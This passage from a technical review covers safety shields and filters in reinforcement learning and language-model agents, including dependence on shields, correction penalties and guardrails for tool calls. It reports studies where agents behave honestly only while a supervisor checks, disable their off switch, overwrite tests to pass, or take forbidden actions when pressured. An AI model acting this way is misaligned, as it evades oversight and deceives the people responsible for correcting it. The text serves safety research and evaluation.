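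The main experiments used deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the Q-values, and two reward designs. The conservative agent earned 30 points for an apple and 100 for winning by eating apples, and lost 100 for a defeat or a tie. It earned nothing for cutting off its opponent and learned to keep its distance. The reckless agent earned 10 for an apple and 100 for any win, and lost 100 for a defeat and 50 for a tie. These rewards encouraged it to move close to the other snake and force a crash.

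Könighofer and colleagues trained agents in four ways, each for 270,000 steps: with no shield, with an ordinary shield at a strict risk threshold of 0.01, with an informed shield at the same threshold, and with an informed shield at a permissive threshold of 0.5. At every crossing, the informed shields gave the agent a reward of −100 for each blocked exit, whether or not the agent would have chosen it. Losing a game carried the same penalty.

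All the shielded versions earned more reward during training than the unshielded one. Every 10,000 steps, the researchers also ran each current policy for 1,000 games without a shield. In these tests, however, the conservative agent collided least if it had trained unshielded. Training it with the strict informed shield led to considerably fewer collisions than training it with the ordinary shield, but training it with the permissive informed shield did not. The advantage of unshielded training was even clearer for the reckless agent.

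After training, the researchers ran each version of the reckless agent for 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the strict shield.

| How the agent trained | Wins without shield | Wins with shield | Average reward without shield | Average reward with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 | 78.13 | 95.97 |
| Ordinary shield, 0.01 | 698 | 906 | 39.06 | 93.26 |
| Informed shield, 0.01 | 776 | 919 | 60.28 | 97.50 |
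| Informed shield, 0.5 | 741 | 925 | 45.05 | 96.89 |

With the shield on, all four agents were about equally good. Without it, the agent from ordinary shielded training won 172 fewer games than the agent trained without a shield. Chance would account for a difference of perhaps 40. Testing the agents only with the shield on would not reveal this gap.

Wins are an imperfect measure of safety, since a snake can also lose because its opponent eats faster. But with the shield on, these agents lost only for that reason, and each won at least 906 games, so most of the extra failures without the shield were probably collisions. A bigger weakness is that Könighofer and colleagues report one result for each kind of training, with no spread across repeated runs, and deep Q-learning results can vary considerably from run to run.

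The penalties recovered only 78 of the 172 missing wins under the strict informed shield and 43 under the permissive one. These agents had received explicit feedback against the blocked exits, so a lack of such feedback cannot fully explain the missing wins. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalty comes too early. A shielded agent loses points for a move that might lead to a crash several steps later, whereas an unshielded agent loses points when it crashes, which may make it easier to learn what to avoid. A lack of practice in dangerous positions could also explain the results, but the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

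Adding a shield after training worked well here. The agent trained without a shield won 913 games once it had one, about as many as the agents trained with it. Training without a shield and adding one afterwards is therefore an attractive option in a game, but a robot trained this way would crash repeatedly while learning.

### A drone that could not fly without its filter

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, made a similar comparison with a simulated quadrotor, which had to fly a figure-eight in five seconds. Its safety filter used model predictive control. The reward, at most 250, depended on how closely the quadrotor followed the path.

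Training with the filter also subtracted α times the squared size of each correction from the reward, and started every episode in a state from which the filter could keep the drone safe. Training without the filter either had no penalty or subtracted a fixed amount for breaking a limit on position, speed or angle. The researchers trained each version five times with PPO. These are the average returns.

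| How the drone trained | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| No filter, penalty of 0.1 per violation | 210.3 | 222.2 |
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, α = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With a small penalty for corrections, the drone flew well under the filter but lost the path almost completely without it. The best setting for filtered flight, α = 1, was among the worst for unfiltered flight. Tuning the penalty for performance with the filter on would therefore have produced a policy that depended heavily on it.

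At α = 10, removing the filter no longer changed the average return, although the spread between flights rose from 14 to 50. Every version of the drone still broke the safety limits without the filter, though larger penalties made this rarer.

Return is also a poor measure of safety in this task, because the permitted area was 5% smaller than the figure-eight and a drone that followed the path perfectly would leave the area. This helps explain why the drones trained without a filter earned higher returns when they flew without one. They had broken the limits on 67% to 83% of training steps, compared with about 0.2% for the filtered drones. The table is strong evidence that performance can depend on a filter, but weaker evidence that safety does.

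Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues write that an agent "may grow dependent on the safety filter", but they do not consider this a problem when the filter stays on. They conclude that engineers should not remove the filter, even after training the agent with a penalty for corrections.

### Agents that ignore, avoid or deceive an overseer

An agent's learning algorithm also affects what it learns from being overruled. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so the trip earns nothing. Going outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, and a robot that takes the shutdowns into account will stay indoors, which is not the intended behavior.

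Q-learning avoids this bias. Its update uses the value of the best action in the next state, even if someone then prevents the robot from taking it. A related algorithm called Sarsa uses the action that actually happens next:

Q(s, a) moves towards r + γ·Q(s′, a′)

If the next action, a′, is a shutdown, Sarsa includes its low value in the estimate for going outside. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning still converges to the best policy for the uninterrupted task, while Sarsa may not. They fix this by drawing a′ from the robot's own policy instead of using the action the person imposed.

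*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends this to any kind of override, including shields. Its *modified-action Markov decision process* adds a function P(a | π, s), the probability that action a is executed in state s under policy π. Without overrides, this equals π(a | s). Because the function can depend on the whole policy, it also covers an overseer who inspects how the agent would behave in other states.

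They tested this with a small game. An agent chooses whether to do a task in a simulation or in reality, and 10% of the time it gets the opposite of its choice. It can complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Honest work earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting the flaw earns 1 more in each case. Whenever the agent enters reality, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the task and the agent gets −3. The last column follows from these rules.

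| Algorithm | Chooses | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and repaired Sarsa | reality | exploits | tries to exploit, gets stopped | −2.6 |
| Ordinary Sarsa | simulation | exploits | tries to exploit, gets stopped | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | reality | works honestly | exploits | 2.7 |

Evolution strategies try variations of a whole policy and favour those with the highest total reward. In this game they found a policy that behaved well during the supervisor's checks and exploited the flaw outside those checks. Ordinary Sarsa went where the supervisor wasn't checking. Q-learning kept running into the supervisor and never adapted. Each algorithm gave the same result in all 100 training runs.

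In a second game, the agent could disable its own off switch. Evolution strategies and ordinary Sarsa learned to do so, while Q-learning and the repaired Sarsa did not. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which introduced this game, attributed such differences to whether an algorithm learns about the policy it is following (*on-policy*) or can learn about a different one (*off-policy*). Langlois and Everitt show that this distinction doesn't determine the outcome, since the repaired Sarsa is on-policy and still ignores the override. The outcome depends on the quantity that the algorithm ends up optimising.

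Q-learning is not guaranteed to prevent dependence on a permanent shield. The proofs that it learns as if the shield were not there require the agent to carry out every action in every state infinitely often. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let some actions through at random and make interruptions certain only in the limit. A permanent shield never lets the unsafe action through, so that action's estimated value never changes, as in the masked example.

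The same algorithm can also ignore a shield or adapt to it depending on one line of training code, which sets the action recorded after an override. Langlois and Everitt's Q-learner ignores the override because it updates its estimate for the action that was executed. If it instead records the action it proposed with the outcome of the replacement, as in the naive method, the override becomes part of the environment and the agent learns to take it into account.

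A policy that ignores an override can still be unsafe without it. The Q-learner in the simulation game would exploit the flaw in reality as soon as the supervisor left, because the reward still favours doing so. Langlois and Everitt still consider this arguably the best of the outcomes, since repeated failed attempts at least show the overseer that the reward is wrong.

### How general is the evidence?

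The direct evidence comes from small networks in games and simulators. The Snake results cover one learning algorithm, and the drone results cover one flight path. Masked agents in μRTS and Craftax also did much worse without their masks, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) describes agents as "overly reliant" on a shield that is suddenly switched off. The direction of the effect is consistent, but its size varies too much to predict for a new task. In the drone experiment alone, the return without a filter ranged from 11 to 211 depending on one penalty setting.

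Studies disagree on the best combination of shielding during training and in use. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023), agents trained under a shield did better with it than agents given one only after training, whose learned strategies could conflict with it. In *Transforming a Quadruped into a Guide Robot for the Visually Impaired* (2023), a study of a robot guide dog, adding a shield only at test time raised the share of episodes without a collision from 0.32 to 0.92 when the sensors were perfect. With noisy sensors, mild shielding during training helped the robot adapt.

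Many engineers have no reason to look for dependence because they intend to keep the filter. *FAITH* (2026) trains a robot's policy through a safety filter, with no safety term in the policy's reward, and deploys the two together. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) calls it critical to use the same filter in training and deployment, so that the policy learns to "cooperate with the filter". In both cases, the policy is meant to rely on the filter. Published results therefore provide little evidence of how common or severe dependence is among shielded policies in practical use.

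The comparison also depends on whether the reward discourages the unsafe action. In Snake, the unshielded agent usually lost 100 points for a collision, so it could learn to avoid collisions without a shield. Similarly, in Oh and colleagues' simulated car experiment, the unfiltered learner broke the safety rules less often as training went on. But if the unsafe action earns reward, unshielded training teaches the agent to take it, as happened with the models in *Steering RL Training*. A policy trained under a block might well behave better than those models after the block was removed, even if it had learned nothing about why the shortcut was forbidden.

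## Can a policy be trained to stay safe after its shield is removed?

A policy may depend on its shield because it has no incentive to avoid unsafe actions, because it has not practiced in dangerous states, or both. To address these problems during training, some researchers withdraw the shield gradually, so that the agent begins to experience the consequences of its unsafe actions. Others protect the agent throughout training but reduce its reward whenever the protection intervenes. In simulation, both approaches have produced policies that are much safer without a shield, though most still sometimes break the safety rule.

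### Fading the shield out

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* compares removing the shield gradually with removing it suddenly in six small grid worlds where the agent can't observe the full state. In one, the agent crosses a maze of traps without knowing exactly where it started or how far each move will take it. In another, a rover with noisy sensors has to reach the far corner before its battery runs out. The other four involve dodging robots, catching a robot before it escapes, and telling valuable rocks from dangerous ones. The shield tracks every state the agent could be in and masks any action that isn't safe in all of them.

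The agents trained for 5,000 episodes with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, and the shield stayed on for the first 1,000. It then either switched off at once or applied with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0. Whenever the shield didn't apply, the agent could take unsafe actions and face the consequences, such as losing 1,000 points for stepping on a trap. The table gives the number of violations, at most one per episode, averaged over the six worlds.

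| Shield | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| Never on | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Faded out | 27 | 5 |

After the shield was suddenly switched off, agents broke the rule in nearly half of the remaining 4,000 training episodes. The training figures overstate the safety of gradual removal, because the shield was still blocking some actions as it faded. But the gap remained after training, with 5 violations after gradual removal and 502 after sudden removal. The claim in the paper's abstract that the agents "remain safe" is too strong even for gradual removal.

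The masked coding agent's results in the previous section suggest why the speed of removal matters. Without its mask, the agent chose to overwrite the tests at 11.7% of steps. If the mask applies at 98% of steps, about 11% of 50-step episodes will include an overwrite. At 90%, about 45% will, and with no mask nearly all will. Fading the mask slowly therefore gives the agent a few bad episodes among many good ones, so it can learn from the difference, whereas removing the mask suddenly leaves hardly any good episodes for comparison.

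Gradually removing the shield leaves whatever penalty the environment provides to deter unsafe actions, so that penalty has to be large enough to work alone. If overwriting the tests still earns a reward of 1, removing the shield gradually will teach the agent to cheat.

Even the agents that suddenly lost their shield ended up safer than those that never had one. They had 4,000 unshielded episodes to adapt, and the shield had already helped them find the reward. In the maze, an agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps, whereas a shielded one reached the goal after about 47. The results therefore show that agents can recover from losing a shield, but not how much they depended on it when it was removed.

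The agents also kept another aid, a running list of the states they might be in, which comes from the same model as the shield. A policy trained with that list can't run without it. Gradual removal suits shields that are stricter than necessary, where violations do little harm, because some violations will happen while the shield is being phased out.

### Charging for each correction

A correction penalty doesn't require the agent to cause any harm. In the quadrotor experiments by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, the filter stayed on throughout training and the reward became

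r − α‖u_proposed − u_executed‖²

where u is the action and α sets the size of the penalty. In principle, an optimal policy never needs correcting, because proposing the replacement itself leads to the same outcome without the charge.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues warn that there is no such guarantee in real training. One reason may be that the squared penalty is close to zero near the limit. In the steering example, the penalty is only α for proposing 11° instead of 10°, compared with 196α for proposing 24°, so it does little to stop a policy from relying on the filter for small corrections.

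Larger penalties made the drone fly more smoothly. An unpenalised controller tends to push against the filter repeatedly, which makes the motors jerk. As the penalty weight α rose from 0.1 to 100, the rate at which the motor commands changed fell from 9.4 to 3.0. With the filter on, the largest penalty gave a return about 5% below the best. At that penalty, removing the filter hardly affected the drone's flying, and the spread between flights rose only from 13 to 19, but the drone still broke the safety limits.

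Corrections can also shrink when the agent isn't penalised for them. Zhou, Zarrouki and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning*, trained an agent to drift a simulated car around a bend. The agent chose how sharply the car should turn, and a filter adjusted this choice to keep the car near its path. The filter made large changes at first and much smaller ones later. The reward already penalised straying from the path, so the agent had a reason to propose safer turns.

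Zhou and colleagues suggest that engineers could remove the filter after enough training to save computing time, but they did not test this. Rare corrections are weak evidence that removing the filter would be safe. Each 18-second run involves 180 decisions. If each decision independently had a 1% chance of being corrected, 84% of runs would include at least one correction, and missing a single correction might be enough to lose control of the car.

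### Ending the episode at the first rescue

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, go further and prove a bound on how often the policy will fail with no protection at all. Their method, SAILR, needs a *backup policy* that is reasonably safe from the starting state, though it doesn't have to be good at the task. A braking routine could serve for a car. The method intervenes when the agent's action is riskier than the backup's by more than a threshold η:

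Q(s, a) − Q(s, μ) > η

Here Q(s, a) is the estimated probability of eventually failing if the agent takes action a and the backup policy μ then takes over. Q(s, μ) is the corresponding probability if the backup takes over immediately.

Suppose the drone's backup policy in the five-cell row always flies west, and η is 0.05. In cell 4, flying west has a risk of 0.10 and hovering 0.19. The method allows flying west, because the backup would do the same, and blocks hovering, because it is riskier by 0.09, which exceeds η. The probabilistic shield with the same threshold had no acceptable action in cell 4. Comparing each action with the backup avoids this deadlock, since the least risky action is never riskier than the backup's.

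When the method intervenes, the backup policy takes control and keeps the system safe, but the agent's episode ends there with a reward of −1, and the agent gets no credit for anything the backup achieves. Staying within the allowed actions never earns less than 0, so an optimal policy never triggers an intervention and behaves the same way once the mechanism is removed.

Real training only gets close to the optimum. If the policy's return is within ε of the best possible in this modified task, Wagener and colleagues prove that

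failure probability ≤ backup's estimated risk + (σ + η)/(1 − γ) + ε

where σ measures how far the risk estimates may fall short, and the failure probability discounts later failures. The guarantee also assumes that the designer knows which states are unsafe and that entering one ends the task.

The bound is useful in practice only when σ + η and ε are very small. With γ = 0.99, a backup risk of 0.01, σ + η = 0.001 and ε = 0.05, the policy may fail with probability up to 0.16. If σ + η is 0.01, the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. The return can be as high as 100 in this setting, so ε = 0.05 means coming within 0.05% of the maximum. A larger penalty for interventions reduces the contribution of ε but weakens a companion guarantee about reward. That guarantee also gets weaker the more often the best policy would have triggered interventions.

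The experiments were more encouraging than these numbers. In one, a simulated two-legged runner called a half-cheetah earned reward for speed but had to keep part of its body within a height range. A runner trained with a rule that planned several steps ahead was consistently safe after the researchers removed the mechanism. It performed about as well as one trained with CPO and had far fewer violations during training.

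A simpler rule predicted the height only one step ahead. It allowed no violations in training, but the resulting policy was consistently unsafe in deployment, so a perfect safety record under a shield does not show that a policy is safe without one. Wagener and colleagues think the runner could reach states where this rule blocked every action. The proof no longer applies in that case, because an agent can collect enough reward on the way to such a state to outweigh the penalty at the end.

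### Charging for takeovers

SAILR hides what happens after an intervention, so the agent doesn't learn how to recover from danger. In *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2021) let a simulated car learn from interventions. A *guardian*, which is a trained driving network, takes over whenever the agent chooses an action that the guardian would be very unlikely to choose. The agent learns from the guardian's driving as well as its own.

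The agent collects reward while the guardian drives well, so it can earn the most by provoking a takeover. Peng and colleagues counter this by limiting the number of takeovers per episode with a Lagrangian method. The multiplier depends on the current excess over that limit, its trend and its accumulated total, which keeps training steadier.

In *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, Li, Peng and Zhou (2022) replaced the network with a person at a steering wheel. Their agent received no reward for driving. Whenever the person took over, it learned to rate the person's actions above its own. It also received a penalty at the start of each takeover, which ranged from 0 if its action pointed in the same direction as the person's to 2 if the two were opposite. Both teams tested their agents alone on roads they hadn't seen in training.

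| Guardian | Charge for takeovers | Success rate alone | Behaviour alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | limit on frequency | 0.85 | drives normally |
| Network | none | 0 | drives off the road |
| Person | based on disagreement | 0.83 | drives cautiously |
| Person | always 1 | 0 | never moves |
| Person | none | 0 | drives off the road |

The fixed penalty probably failed because people react late. By the time the person takes over, the agent may already be steering away from danger, and a fixed penalty punishes it for the correct action. A penalty based on how much the agent's action differs from the person's is small in that case. The two versions that failed with a human guardian were each trained only once, but the agent trained without any penalty failed in the same way with the network guardian, where Peng and colleagues repeated their experiments five times.

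Neither method guarantees safety after the guardian is removed. Peng and colleagues' theorem bounds risk only during training, and it assumes that the guardian rarely makes unsafe choices. Guardians that completed only 60% or 30% of their own drives led to more accidents in training and worse agents. Training also requires a good guardian from the start. Peng and colleagues trained theirs in the simulator, where crashes do no harm, using a Lagrangian version of PPO.

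### The case for leaving the shield on

A policy's dependence on its filter does no harm if the filter is always there, and Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues point out that removing the filter loses the safety guarantee and may reduce performance. Preparing a policy for the filter's removal can also reduce reward, as it did with α = 100, whereas a perfect filter still lets the policy reach the best safe return. These are strong reasons to keep the filter on a robot that has an accurate model and can run the filter fast enough.

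It is a weaker argument against preparing for the filter to fail, because an engineer can train the policy to need few corrections and still keep the filter. Suppose the mask on a coding agent fails to load for one task in 1,000. Over a million tasks, it would be missing from about 1,000. The agent trained only with the mask would overwrite the tests in about 998 of those, and the agent trained with a penalty in about 16. If the mask never fails, neither agent will overwrite any tests.

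A filter can also let some violations through while it is on. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues used a simulator with added noise and randomly varied dynamics to train controllers for a real drone. The filter allowed for model errors of up to 0.0515, although the largest they had measured was 0.1267. It could also relax the safety limits when it could not otherwise find a solution. The drone broke the limits on 11.9% of training steps with α = 0.1 and on 2.7% with α = 10.

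In the earlier simulation, where the model was accurate, the size of the penalty made almost no difference to violations during training. The penalty seems to matter more when the filter is unreliable, perhaps because the policy stops operating so close to the limit. But the figures for the noisy simulator varied widely between runs, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Some shields can't be kept after training. A human guardian can't ride in every car, and Wagener and colleagues point out that some control methods rely on planning that is too slow to use in deployment. In such cases, the designer has to make the policy safe on its own or find a shield that needs less human effort or computation.

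Staying safe without the shield is even harder in a new setting. Li and colleagues trained an agent in one simulated town and tested it alone in another. It completed 35% of its drives and averaged 11.8 safety violations per episode. Ordinary PPO had the same success rate but averaged 80.8 violations, even with more than 60 times as much training data. Learning from takeovers helped, but the resulting driver was still unsafe.

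Penalising a policy whenever the shield corrects its actions prepares it to act without the shield, but not to handle dangers that the shield fails to recognise, as in Road Runner.

### What a block and a penalty achieve together

The clearest benefit of combining shielding with penalties is fewer violations during training. In experiments by Li and colleagues, a soft actor-critic agent that learned from penalties alone performed about as well in testing as an agent trained with a human guardian. It completed 82% of its test drives with 0.73 violations per episode, while the guarded agent completed 83% with 0.79. But the penalty-only agent caused about 2,768 violations during training, while the guarded agent caused about 30. The guarded agent also needed only 30,000 training steps, with the person in control for 8,316 of them, while the penalty-only agent needed a million.

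The combination can also produce a safer policy when training is short. After about 200,000 training steps, Peng and colleagues' agent averaged 0.56 collisions per test episode, compared with 8.68 for a soft actor-critic agent trained with penalties alone. The two driving studies used different rewards and training roads, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. Together they suggest that an agent trained with penalties alone can become as safe if it is allowed to crash often enough during training.

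The final policies are still less safe than the shield or guardian they replace. The human driver in Li and colleagues' study averaged 0.16 violations per episode, about a fifth of the trained agent's rate. In Snake, the strict informed shield recovered fewer than half of the wins that agents lost through ordinary shielded training. A penalty for blocked proposals doesn't give the agent practice in dangerous states, but fading the shield or learning from a guardian's rescues can. A promising combination would be to penalise corrections first, then fade the shield once the agent makes few unsafe proposals.

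If training continues after the shield is removed, it still needs some penalty for unsafe behavior. In the drone task, for example, the highest return lay outside the permitted area, so further training without a shield or a penalty would reward the policy for leaving that area.

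## How are shields built for language-model agents, and how well do they work?

Developers mostly add shields to language-model agents after training, by wrapping the model in a program that checks what it tries to do. The model's weights stay the same, so experiments with these shields measure how well they work while they are on, but can't show what a model would learn from being trained under one.

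A language-model agent acts by writing *tool calls*. Each call names a *tool* provided by the developer, such as a function that looks up an order, and fills in its arguments. The surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The model writes each call one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. A shield can act while the model is writing a call or before the software runs the finished call.

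### One call, three designs

In one task from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service jobs, a customer asks to return a camera and gives an order number. The shop's policy requires the agent to confirm the customer's identity first. If the agent skips this step and calls get_order_details, it could reveal someone else's order.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a language for writing rules that software checks before it runs a tool. Each rule has a trigger, some conditions and a response. Here the trigger would be the call to get_order_details, and the condition would be that no identity check has succeeded. The response can be to end the task, ask a person for approval, run a preset action, or tell the model which rule it broke and let it choose again. AgentSpec is a post-shield because it checks each action after the model chooses it. Running a preset action is the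 same as action replacement in robotics, but telling the model which rule it broke only works because the model can read the message.

Agent-C, the system in Kamath, Zhang and colleagues' *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), intervenes earlier. It lets the model write the call and provisionally adds it to the record of earlier calls. It then translates the record and the policy into logical formulas, and a solver checks whether any continuation could still satisfy the policy. In this case no continuation could, because the identity check had to come before the call. Agent-C deletes the call and the model writes another, with a penalty on repeating the same violation. If the model runs out of attempts, Agent-C issues a harmless error call instead.

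This design falls between a mask and a post-shield. The model proposes the forbidden call, but the shield blocks it before it runs. If the model simply resampled until it wrote a permitted call, each permitted call would come up in proportion to its original probability, as it would under a mask. Nobody has to list the forbidden calls beforehand, because the shield checks each call after the model writes it.

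Deleting part of a call requires access to the model's token probabilities, which companies selling closed models don't fully provide. With those models, Agent-C resends the prompt until it gets a permitted call. Kamath and colleagues compared the two methods on the small open model Qwen3-8B. Resending the prompt was just as safe, but the model completed 37% of retail tasks instead of 42% and wrote about two-thirds more tokens.

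*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) returns to the safety game used in classical shield synthesis. Language models first translate a company's written manual into temporal-logic rules and limits on tool-call arguments. A program then builds the game, treating tool results as the opponent's moves. In each situation, it marks the tools that would break a rule or make a violation unavoidable, and those that would bring the task closer to completion. Agent-C's solver, by contrast, checks only whether some continuation would work, so it doesn't plan for the worst result a tool could return.

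MENTOR can apply these marks in two ways. Its *prompt shield*, a type of post-shield, refuses the forbidden call and sends the agent the rule it broke and a suggested call, here the identity check. Its *token shield* changes the probabilities as the model writes. Suppose the model assigns probability 0.7 to looking up the order, 0.2 to checking identity and 0.1 to transferring the customer to a person, and that each tool's name is a single token. Masking the order lookup would change these to 0, 0.67 and 0.33. MENTOR also adds 0.5 to the identity check before rescaling, which gives 0, 0.875 and 0.125. This bonus grows the longer the agent goes without making the helpful call.

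The token shield restricts each argument separately, so the model could still write a forbidden combination of arguments. MENTOR therefore also checks the finished call, making this version a mask followed by a post-shield.

### Violations and completed tasks

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on a benchmark of 750 risky requests to a coding agent. The agent tried to run code for 422 of them, and the rules flagged 333 of those programs. The rules flagged 91% after excluding two of the 25 risk categories, in which the agent's 58 programs didn't contain the requested flaw. The researchers wrote the rules from the benchmark's descriptions of the risks, so the result is stronger evidence that AgentSpec can express such rules than that it catches unfamiliar dangers. When a language model wrote the rules after seeing a tenth of the cases, they caught 87% of the risky code.

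In a separate test with simulated household robots, AgentSpec stopped every hazardous task. The share of safe tasks that the robots completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.

Kamath and colleagues compared Agent-C with AgentSpec and with DynaGuard, a language model that judges whether each call follows the policy. The table shows results for the open model Qwen3-32B on 115 retail tasks. The last column covers 17 further tasks in which the customer wanted something the policy forbids.

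| Shield | Followed the policy | Completed the task within the policy | Did the forbidden harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 13.7% |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 19.6% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 2.0% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 0% |

Kamath and colleagues prove that Agent-C never issues a call that breaks its rules, so the 100% is expected as long as the rules match the written policy. The improvement in completed tasks is more informative, although an unshielded agent gets no credit for tasks it finishes by breaking the policy. On airline tasks, the same model completed slightly more with AgentSpec (38.7%) than with Agent-C (35.8%). Agent-C also raised the average time per task from 333 to 480 seconds.

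Even stronger models need a shield, though less often. Without one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the policy in 93% of ordinary retail tasks. When customers pushed for something forbidden, it followed the policy in only 24% of tasks and took the harmful action in 29%. The Agent-C shield reduced the harm rate to zero and raised completion of ordinary tasks from 76.5% to 80.5%.

Anand and colleagues used a stricter measure, the share of tasks that an agent gets right in all five attempts. With the prompt shield, GPT-5.4 mini improved from 21% to 40% on retail tasks and from 34% to 61% on airline tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved less, from 23% to 26% on retail tasks and from 55% to 64% on airline tasks.

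Which version of MENTOR worked better depended on the model and the task. On one benchmark, the small model Llama 3.1 8B sometimes failed to follow the prompt shield's advice, and the token shield raised its score from roughly 5–20% to 30–60%. On banking tasks from another benchmark, the same model's score rose from 0% to 76% with the prompt shield but only to 43% with the token shield.

MENTOR's checks are exact, but language models supply some of their inputs. One model translates the manual, and another turns customers' requests and free-text results into facts that the rules can use. An error in either step can make the shield enforce the wrong thing. Anand and colleagues found that compliance dropped when a weaker model translated the manual.

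### Exact rules and judgement

Researchers often call shields for language models *guardrails*. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) distinguish *symbolic* guardrails, which apply exact rules in program code, from *neural* ones, which rely on a model's judgement. They examined the policies for an airline agent, an in-car assistant and a medical-records assistant. The medical benchmark had no policy, so they generated one with language models. Symbolic guardrails could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements in these policies, or 74%.

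Most of these needed only a simple check, such as whether a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. Five of the 93 needed rules about the order of calls or the flow of information, which are the focus of much of the research.

Four kinds of requirement resisted exact rules:

- how the agent should speak, such as staying neutral
- a ban on making up information
- the order of steps in a conversation, such as asking who the customer is before asking about the trip
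- rules that depend on common sense, such as offering compensation only if the customer explicitly asks for it

A shield can enforce the order of tool calls, as Agent-C and MENTOR do, but enforcing the order of questions in a conversation is harder. Developers can sometimes replace a vague requirement with an exact one that a shield can enforce. For instance, they could block compensation until the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation", but this would deny compensation to customers who ask for it in other words.

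Hong and colleagues then ran the agents with and without symbolic guardrails for the enforceable requirements. The guardrails reject every call that breaks one of these requirements, so the researchers measured violations only in the runs without guardrails.

| Agent and model | Runs that broke a rule, no guardrails | Tasks completed, no guardrails | Tasks completed, with guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
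| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

The agents broke these rules even though the full policy was in their instructions. With guardrails, completion rose in every case, although the two airline increases could be due to chance. A shield that enforces clear rules therefore doesn't have to make an agent less useful.

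All three agents had a narrow job and a fixed set of tools. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 safety benchmarks and found only five with checkable rules that covered everything the agent did, and all five were for agents of this kind.

Judgement is much harder to automate. For *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) built 45 computer tasks in which a harmless instruction becomes risky because of what else is on the machine. In one, the user asks the agent to clear their YouTube history, but the browser also holds other history that the agent should keep. The best guardrail model they tested judged 80% of proposed actions correctly across a broad set of examples, but only half of those taken from these risky tasks. Adding it reduced the number of tasks the agent finished unsafely from 17 to 15, while the number finished safely stayed at 28.

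### Guardrails that predict consequences

A *predictive guardrail* uses a language model to predict what an action would lead to, then blocks the action if the predicted outcome looks dangerous. The probabilistic shields described earlier also look ahead, but they calculate risk from an explicit model of the environment rather than relying on a language model's guess.

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four models on digital office work and simulated household tasks. The arrows show the change when the guardrail could block actions. The first two columns are scores out of 100.

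| Model | Safety score, digital tasks | Completion score, digital tasks | Household tasks confirmed as completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

The guardrail raised every safety score on the digital tasks, but it increased safe completion of the household tasks for only one of the four models. It also increased token use about sixfold on the digital tasks and threefold on the household tasks.

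The forecasts tended to miss more dangers further into the future, where prediction should be most useful. The gains in safety also did not depend on accurate forecasts. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the forecasts for Qwen3.5-27B with irrelevant text, its safety score rose by another 3.5 points while its completion score fell by 10.5. When they inverted the forecasts, safety reached 90.1 and completion fell to 13.7. An agent that does very little has few chances to break a rule, so a guardrail's safety score is hard to interpret without the completion score.

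### What agents do after a refusal

A language model can read a shield's refusal and change its plan within the same task, whereas a robot's policy usually changes only if later training takes the shield's override into account. Hong and colleagues think this may be why their guardrails didn't reduce task completion. In the records they inspected, the error message identified the requirement the call had broken, so the agent could try a permitted alternative instead of finishing with the wrong result.

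Blocking an action without suggesting an alternative can leave the agent unable to proceed. In one of Anand and colleagues' tests, DynaGuard wrongly required the user's confirmation and blocked about 50 calls in a row, including harmless searches. In another, a customer wanted a business-class seat, but the manual allowed only economy. AgentSpec blocked the business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs without suggesting an alternative, and five runs ended with no flight booked. MENTOR blocked the same request and suggested an economy booking.

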